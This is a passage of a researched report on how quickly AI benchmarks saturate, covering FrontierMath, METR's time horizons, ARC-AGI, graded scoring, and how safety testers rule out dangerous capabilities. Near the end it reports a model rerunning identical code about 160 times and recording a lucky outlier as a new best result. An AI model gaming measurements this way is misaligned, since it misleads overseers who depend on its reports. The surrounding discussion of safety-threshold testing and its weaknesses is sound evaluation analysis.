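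Such an answer is also hard to guess. One public problem had the answer 281,718,171,540 before Epoch AI corrected the problem's wording. vEnhance describes the organisers as "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answer a solver might guess from a pattern in small cases.

This design may have let AI solve the problems sooner than their human solving times suggest. Suppose a mathematician needs 20 hours for a problem: five to read the relevant papers, ten to write and run a program, and five to find the key idea. A model may already have learned what is in the papers and can write the program in minutes, so only the five-hour search for the key idea would be hard for it.

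For Tier 4, Epoch AI brought about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 and offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's model o4-mini couldn't solve. That is about 34 times the cost of a GPQA question. At that rate, all 50 problems in the tier would have cost $375,000. Because the offer rewarded only problems that o4-mini failed, some of the tier's low starting scores may reflect that model's particular weaknesses.

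### What mathematicians expected, and what happened

In 2024 Epoch AI showed some of FrontierMath's hardest problems to Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist. Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. He thought that in the near term, solving one without an expert in the field would take something like a graduate student from a related field, working with AI and computer algebra software.

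The best models solved less than 2% of the benchmark when it came out. Less than two years later, a model scored nearly perfectly on Tier 4, which Epoch AI had written to be harder than the original set. Tao had seen only a sample of the problems, and one forecast is little evidence of how well mathematicians in general make such predictions. But his forecast was far off, even though he was well placed to judge the mathematics.

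The table lists some Tier 4 scores. The two from 2025 come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers the problem set before its correction in June 2026.

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

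Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 by solving one of the 48 problems, and connection errors had cut short its work on eight others. The best score at launch, about 5%, meant solving two or three problems. Differences that small could easily be luck, so the scores could hardly be used to rank the leading models in the first months. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, but it separated the best models for only about ten of those months.

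Even then, the benchmark separated the models only roughly. Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 was five or six problems, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points if we treat the two scores as independent. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. The problems were so expensive that Epoch AI could afford only a few dozen, too few to measure small differences between models.

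Some of the rise in late 2025 may also have come from a change in the test. That November, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text for reasoning, because they were increasingly reaching the previous limit.

### How METR timed its tasks

METR instead spent its money on measuring how long people need to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and applied it to 12 leading models released since 2019. METR hired skilled professionals, gave them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and asked them to finish as quickly as possible.

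METR then took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five.

The first version of the suite had about 170 tasks. METR collected more than 800 human attempts at them, which took 2,529 hours, or about 17 hours for each of the 148 tasks with a measured time. The longer tasks took far more. People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at those tasks, so almost half of the attempts produced no usable completion time.

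Leaving out people's failed attempts can make a task look shorter than it is, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours. METR excluded these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Three weeks of extra room

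METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

About three weeks later, METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on more than 80% of the suite. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though METR staff have also given 60 hours as the upper bound. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

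A simple example shows why the interval was so wide. Suppose a model tries 30 tasks that each take people 12 hours, and solves 15. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the tasks double in length, as in the earlier example, its horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 29 hours. METR's actual upper bound was even higher, because the suite had few tasks much longer than 12 hours and the human times for most of those were estimates.

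Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had also expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the forecast gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks. The working-week horizon that Faisal reported in November is close to the upper figure in Cotra's forecast.

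### What METR has done since

METR now relies less on the old suite. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model on five difficult tasks over ten business days. In one, a model competes to train a small language model as fast as possible under constraints. This task has no answer key, so better models can keep beating the previous result until they reach the limits of the hardware.

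To assess Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on the same task, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Such evidence can show a large improvement, but one main task isn't enough to place many models precisely on a scale.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, revisited the time horizon with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of it. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

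The scores still showed progress. A year earlier, models' designs were "clearly below the bar", while those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". A task like this may distinguish between models for longer than one with an answer key, but it takes more work after it is written because a researcher has to read every attempt.

METR has also tried to measure how much a model helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

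The same eight-hour task can keep distinguishing between models as long as better models help people work faster. However, each comparison needs new participants. This pilot also used only one task, so the result may not apply to other research.

### The cost of the next step

If METR added 50 tasks that each take 32 hours and had two people complete each one, timing them would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist work. That is more than METR collected for its entire first suite, and it doesn't include the time needed to write the tasks.

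At GPQA's average of $95 an hour, those hours would cost $304,000. Experienced engineers may charge much more, and at $300 an hour they would cost $960,000. METR would need about 6,400 hours if half of the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the first suite, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

This would have delayed saturation only briefly. In February, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which was 1.4 doublings short of 32 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would have had even odds of solving 32-hour tasks by late July. With a horizon of about 40 hours in November, they would already solve more than half of them.

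METR could save money by timing fewer people. A comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, instead of having people attempt it. But someone would still have to check those estimates against real times, and the judges would be least reliable on tasks longer than any that people had completed. The comment also points out that most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. It depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and information that a test has to leave out.

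### Benchmarks that saturate before release

Models keep improving while people build a benchmark. If building takes six months and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows 3.2-fold by the benchmark's release. A task three times as long as the initial horizon looks hard when work begins, but a new model would have about even odds of solving it when the benchmark comes out.

This happened with many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, the benchmark of rebuilt programs. Tom Adamczewski did most of the engineering himself and thinks three engineers would have been much faster. More people can write tasks in parallel, but they can't speed up the steps that one person has to do, such as designing the shared testing system.

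Reviewing can become a bottleneck too. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians worked on their problems independently, but Burnham reviewed every one.

Burnham advises releasing a small sample of hard tasks early and dropping the project if models solve them. Before that, an organiser can spend half a day trying to get a current model to do one of the tasks. This avoids months of wasted work but only shows what today's models can do. If a benchmark takes six months to prepare, the organiser still has to guess how good models will be by then.

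### Expert-written benchmarks in a larger sample

Akhtar and colleagues sorted 60 benchmarks by how their makers produced the questions, and found that those curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. In the raw figures, crowdsourced benchmarks, whose questions come from large numbers of ordinary paid workers, were more saturated.

This is hard to interpret because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and ages differed significantly between the categories (p = 0.0017). Fully synthetic benchmarks, whose questions are generated by computers, also had low saturation, but most of them were new. Akhtar and colleagues write in the body of the paper that expert-driven and adversarial design "may improve robustness", but in the abstract they present the effect of expert curation as a finding.

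Expert curation also doesn't necessarily mean long authoring time. Their two examples of expert-curated benchmarks that remained unsaturated are ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard. People can solve many ARC-AGI puzzles in minutes, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of existing tasks on which models had done worse than the average person. Both benchmarks probably lasted because of the kind of task they set, not because an expert spent days on each item.

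The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9. People had therefore had more time both to find faults in them and to build better models, so this comparison also leaves it unclear whether careful work makes a benchmark last longer.

### What the extra work bought

The next table compares the benchmarks that took longer to write with MMLU, whose questions students collected from practice exams and other free sources. The last column gives an estimate of how much AI improved while each benchmark was useful. It uses the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, with growth of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 since. Applying the second rate to 2026 is an extrapolation.

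| Benchmark | Work per item | Useful life | Growth in AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Little, since students collected existing questions | About 3 years 8 months | 1.3 units |
| GPQA | About $223 | About 2 years | 1.3 units |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About $200 in prizes | At least 19 months | At least 1.1 units |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | $7,500 for some problems | 14 months | 0.8 units |
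| METR's task suite | About 17 hours of timing | 11 months | 0.6 units |

The table appears to contradict the idea that benchmarks last longer when their questions take longer to write. The cheapest questions lasted longest, and Humanity's Last Exam has outlasted Tier 4 even though each of its questions cost a small fraction as much.

But models were much more capable when GPQA was released than when MMLU was. The best score at release was 43.9% on MMLU and 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, and both tests have four options per question. Both then lasted through about the same growth in model ability. MMLU's questions came from existing exams, but three years later, GPQA's makers had to pay specialists to write questions that would give a similar starting score. A new set of MMLU-style questions released in 2025 would have been nearly saturated from the start.

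This fits the lifetime formula, in which harder questions delay the rise in scores without slowing it. Time since release therefore leaves out much of the benefit of the extra work of writing harder questions. It is better to compare how the same models score on easier and harder questions at the same time.

FrontierMath comes closest to this, because the same organisation made both Tiers 1–3 and the harder Tier 4, and both cover the same subject. In Epoch AI's tests on Tiers 1–3, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% in June 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November. If the log-odds of a correct answer rose steadily in between, Google's models passed 19% in about mid-August. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4 in November, so by that estimate Google's models took about three months longer to reach the same score on the harder problems.

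That estimate is rough, because the margin of error on the Tier 4 score alone allows a delay of about two to five months, and the larger reasoning allowance in November also affects it. If Tier 4 problems take people four times as long as the others, and the horizon doubles every four months, the delay should be eight months. The estimated delay is shorter, possibly because models do much of the extra reading and calculation easily.

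Benchmarks do seem to last longer when their questions take more hours to write, but each extra month takes more work than the last. Once questions take long enough to write that they challenge the best current models, extra work seems to add little time. The evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks that also differ in subject, size and scoring, so it can't show how many months a given amount of work will add.

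## Can a question be quick to write and still stay hard?

Writing a question quickly limits how hard it can be, mainly because the author also has to work out the answer. This limit is weaker for tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find, because the author needs only a way to check them.

Factoring is a simple example. Suppose an author multiplies two 10-digit primes and asks for the factors of the result. By hand, the multiplication takes about 100 single-digit steps. A solver who tries one divisor after another may need up to 10 billion divisions. With 20-digit primes, the author's work grows fourfold, while the solver's grows by a factor of 10 billion. Even with the faster methods computers usually use, the solver's work grows much faster than the author's.

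Factoring questions would still make a poor benchmark. A model that can run programs would use a standard factoring program, so all the leading models would succeed on numbers the program can factor and fail on larger ones. A task can distinguish between models only if better models are more likely to find the answer.

### Unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of research problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Each has a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the problems generally ask for an object, such as a whole-number solution to an equation, that can be checked this way but that nobody could find by brute force.

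One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A program can check a grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to try. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

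The number of problems AI has solved depends partly on how one counts joint work with humans. Another solved problem was to find an equation whose solutions have a particular set of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. One of the people who solved it said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans, but in September it introduced a "human + AI" label because it had seen several such cases. Judging by its change log, most of the benchmark's 50 or so problems were still open in mid-September.

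That may already be out of date. One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about the shape of spaces. In December OpenAI published a disproof by an internal model, and proof-checking software verified the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Anyone who writes an open problem for a benchmark needs a reliable verifier, but not a solution. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. It removed another because the smallest solution might be too large to check. It also dropped the first problem that AI had solved, a conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough.

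Each problem also stops being useful once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have read it. Epoch AI therefore retires the problem and doesn't give models percentage scores. Nobody knows the highest possible score either. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect mathematician would solve only 30 to 45 problems in a set of 50. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the editorial board, wrote in the board's comments for Epoch AI that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

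Verifiers also exclude much of mathematics, because they can check an example but usually not a general argument. Dan Romik, another board member, points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would fit the format but a proof would not. This benchmark therefore could not have registered one of the most important results of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis that November.

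### Problems that need a formal proof

Proof-checking software such as Lean removes this restriction. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The benchmark needed little new writing because Bloom already ran a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, and others had already translated 50 of the 68 statements into Lean. The difficulty comes from the problems' history of failed attempts rather than from the time spent writing the benchmark.

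Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to over $220,000.

The low scores may partly reflect the cost of writing formal proofs. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later formal version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Binder roughly estimates that finding a solution cost AI developers $110 on average, based on nine problems, and that writing a Lean proof cost $940, based on 49. If those figures are about right, a $300 budget could often cover finding a proof but not writing it in Lean.

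By 29 October, 17 of the 68 originally unsolved problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. To compare later models fairly, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before those models' training cutoffs, but this shrinks the benchmark.

AI is now solving well-known open problems quickly. Binder ranked problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers, and found that 95 of the top 300 had been solved in the six months to December 2026. Before 2026, about 1% were solved per year. If the recent rate continued, half the problems on a fixed list of this kind would be solved in about 11 months. The rate was similar for famous and less famous problems, so choosing more heavily studied problems wouldn't obviously make the list last longer.

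Many open problems remain. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. That is about 9%, including problems for which the model solved only special cases. Organisers could keep replacing solved problems for some time, but someone would have to choose each new set and check the problems' formal statements.

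### Rebuilding larger and larger programs

In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs, so the original programmers have already done most of the work of creating each task. Epoch AI and METR can make a harder task by choosing a larger program.

Programs range from around ten lines of code for the smallest command-line tools to tens of millions for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the hardest tasks so far had about 100,000 lines. One of them is Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024.

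As of May 2026, the best models could reliably rebuild most of the programs but couldn't finish the very largest, even after using hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Adamczewski guessed that they could finish those too with a larger budget, though he was very unsure.

If he is right, choosing a larger program may mostly make a task longer rather than harder. Suppose a program has 1,000 independent parts, and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It would have only a 37% chance of getting them all right on the first try. But it can compare its program's output with the original's, so it can find and fix the one or two faulty parts. A program ten times as large would then need about ten times as much work, but not much more skill. Large programs are rarely this easy to divide, so size probably adds some difficulty.

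Long runs are expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a billion-token run would cost between $10,000 and $50,000, before any discount for repeated input. Few evaluators could afford to run many such tasks on every new model.

MirrorCode is also unusual as a programming task because most programmers don't have a finished copy of the software they are writing. Good results therefore show that a model can follow an exact specification, but not that it can decide what a program should do.

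### Tasks with no top score

In an optimisation task, a model is scored on how good its result is, rather than on whether it matches one correct answer. ALE-Bench uses 40 programming contests in which people compete for the highest score. AlgoTune tests whether models can make numerical programs run faster, and PostTrainBench tests whether they can improve another language model by training it further. Whoever writes such a task needs a way to measure results but doesn't need to know the best possible one.

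Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that such a benchmark needn't count as saturated when models match a human baseline, because the models can keep improving. On PostTrainBench, he sees no reason for them to stop at 51.1%. Program speed presumably has some limit, and models' scores would bunch together again near it, but that limit may be far above what people have achieved.

A benchmark loses this advantage if it only records whether a model passed. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) propose a graded score that gives credit for beating the reference result. For a quantity J, such as speed, the score is

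s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Here J_base is a weak starting result and J_ref is a strong one, usually by a human expert. The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and a result that fails the basic check gets 0. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert has made it twice as fast:

| Result | Pass or fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 0 | 0.49 |
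| 2 times as fast | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times as fast | 1 | 2 |
| 16 times as fast | 1 | 3 (4 without the cap) |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of speed earns the same credit. The cap stops one extreme result from dominating the average.

Dong and colleagues applied both scoring methods to the same attempts on several benchmarks. They then took the top ten models, or all seven for SWE-fficiency, and grouped those whose scores were statistically indistinguishable, so more groups mean a finer ranking.

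| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Groups with pass or fail | Groups with graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

The pass mark on ALE-Bench was the median human contestant's score. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, which made the whole top ten look equal. The graded score separated the ten into three groups, although with only 40 contests Dong and colleagues are confident of only two.

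Raising the pass mark worked less well. When Dong and colleagues used the contest winner's score as the pass mark instead, the top ten newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest. Like any test item of fixed difficulty, a single pass mark can separate models only within a limited range of ability.

Dong and colleagues conclude that much of the saturation of agent benchmarks comes from how they are scored. The ALE-Bench result supports this, but ALE-Bench already uses a continuous score, so the experiment shows what would have been lost with a pass mark. Graded scoring helped only a little on AlgoTune and made the ranking on MLE-bench slightly coarser. It seems to help mainly when the best models have already passed most of the tasks.

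Some benchmarks already measure a useful quantity but report only a pass or fail. Dong and colleagues found this in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the model must speed up a database query, and the test measures the running time only to check whether it is below a limit.

They reran 13 of these tasks with four models and recorded the measurements. Three models had tied on passes, but on a task about investment portfolios, one of them, Claude Opus 5, typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast. Over all 13 tasks, the graded results separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass or fail separated three. This difference was only just statistically significant. With three attempts per task, the experiment gives better evidence of differences on individual tasks than of an overall ranking.

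Graded credit also doesn't work for every benchmark. Dong and colleagues looked at 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none that measured a quantity that could serve as a score, since a bug fix either works or doesn't. Rewriting the tasks to reward faster code would make them test a different skill. Running times also depend on the computer, so an evaluator would have to time the starting and reference programs again on the same machine as the submitted code.

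### Opponents and judges

In a game, the difficulty depends on the opponent. A benchmark author can use an existing game instead of writing questions, and the game can keep distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones as long as one beats another more often than chance. If every model improves equally, the matches become harder.

However, close matches need many games. A model that wins 60% of its games against another needs about 100 games for its lead to reach two standard errors, while one that wins 52% needs about 2,500. The result also shows only which model is better at that game. Burnham notes that the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, the world champion, did not signal the arrival of general machine intelligence.

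Burnham suggests card games such as Magic: The Gathering. A model would play a series of games and try to improve from one to the next, as people do. In May 2026, he thought the evidence on whether models can do this was negative, though patchy.

Human contests with judges are another source of ready-made tasks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded Google's anonymous solutions by the same process as the students'. The benchmark's organisers didn't have to write problems or a marking scheme. But the judging takes a lot of skilled work and the contest happens only once a year, so developers can't test every new model this way. The contest also has a maximum mark, so it can saturate like any other test.

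### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

Benchmark authors can also look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, then has to apply the same rule to a new grid. An author who has thought of a rule can make the examples quickly, but the solver has to work out the rule from them.

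ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for years, but it is now saturated. OpenAI lists scores between 97.5% and 98.5% for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On ARC-AGI-2, the same models score between 89.2% and 95.0%.

Cheaper systems have improved quickly too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the annual ARC Prize competition scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The entries ran without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary improvements rather than one breakthrough.

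ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game. But the games were not quick to write. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of games that designers made by hand, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to get a human baseline.

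Even so, ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about six months:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The March score comes from The Decoder, the May score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

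The scoring rule made low scores more likely. It divides the number of actions a person takes by the number a model takes, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model could finish every game and still score close to zero. But ARC Prize found that once leading models understood a game, they usually played about as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

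The test setup also affected scores. In the standard version, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with features that also preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. But tripling GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% would give only 1.3%, so weak memory alone probably doesn't explain the low scores in the spring.

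ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A high score shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but it doesn't show how well the model would learn a new job.

Everyday visual tasks may be closer to ordinary work. Burnham and his colleagues laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, then gave models a photograph of them and the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each piece first appears. In May 2026, the top models scored around 40%. Limited experiments suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI had no strong human baseline.

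This test took little effort to create because the product's designers had already written the instructions that contain the answers. It was hard for models because they were worse at seeing than at reasoning about text, but that gap could close quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 on transcribing printed string quartets and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

Trick questions are even quicker to write. For example, some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. But Burnham thinks such mistakes are getting harder to find, and doubts they matter much in practice, because a model doing a larger task would often notice and correct them. Scores on SimpleBench, which contains questions of roughly this kind, came close to the human average within about a year and a half.

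## Does rapid saturation make benchmarks useless?

Saturation harms some uses of benchmarks more than others. A company choosing between two models can switch to a newer benchmark when an old one saturates. Safety testers have a harder problem because they often want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, which requires tests that the model fails.

### Why safety claims need low scores

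Testers who want to rule out a danger usually argue that any model capable of the dangerous work would pass a certain test, and that the model they are testing fails it. If the model passes, they can no longer make this argument. But passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the test may be much easier than the real work.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to 44%.

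If models improve until even those without the ability pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the testers' estimate unchanged at 20%, and they will hardly ever see a fail.

METR's time horizon has the same weakness. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. The suite had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, so the upper estimate of the model's horizon was very uncertain.

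A low score is also weak evidence if the testers didn't draw out the model's best performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of code, and the company estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Testers who used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model fell well short of the 40-hour mark.

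### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra safeguards. In February 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk would no longer work.

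According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold, so they no longer helped to rule out that it had reached the threshold. It scored 0.612 on a set of small research tasks, above the limit of 0.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already passed that limit with 0.604.

Opus 4.6 didn't pass everything. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for an unusual programming language. Its compiler passed 66% of the complex tests, well short of the required 90%. On 45 of the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 on average, just below the threshold of 22.5. Tests that reject correct fixes could easily account for a gap that small.

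Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, some of whom had also given seemingly inconsistent answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. In the end, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

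METR examined this reasoning and published METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, for several reasons:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked unanimous.
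- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the result in one direction.
- One of those five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold, so "0 of 16" was inaccurate.
- The survey's wording referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have encouraged low estimates.

METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers. If models did all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

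Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. That evidence is useful, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

Besides the survey, Anthropic had found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It called the case for ruling out the threshold weaker than for any earlier model. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the test could no longer settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the report would be in place either way.

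### How Anthropic has judged later models

In April 2026, Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and stopped treating the research tests as evidence that a model was below the threshold. It still reported some of the scores so that readers could compare models:

| Test | Limit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of code, standard scaffold | 300× | 252× | 190× | 399× |
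| Making the training of a small language model faster | 4× | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Small research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

All three models score far above the limit on the second test, so it can't rule anything out. But the test has no maximum score, and the models' scores still differ clearly. A test can therefore remain useful for comparing models after it stops being useful for safety claims.

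Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold those discussions.

By then the policy had a different threshold. A model would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress enough to fit roughly two years of it into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to this, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and seen where it failed. In one case, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

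Such failures may be better evidence than a survey, because they come from the work that the threshold describes. But outsiders can't check how Anthropic chose the examples or weighed them against the model's successes. The company acknowledged that it was hard to explain the basis for its judgement clearly to others.

Anthropic has also compared a new model with one it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This argument requires only a test that can rank the two models. However, any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one, and the argument can't be used for a model more capable than any already assessed.

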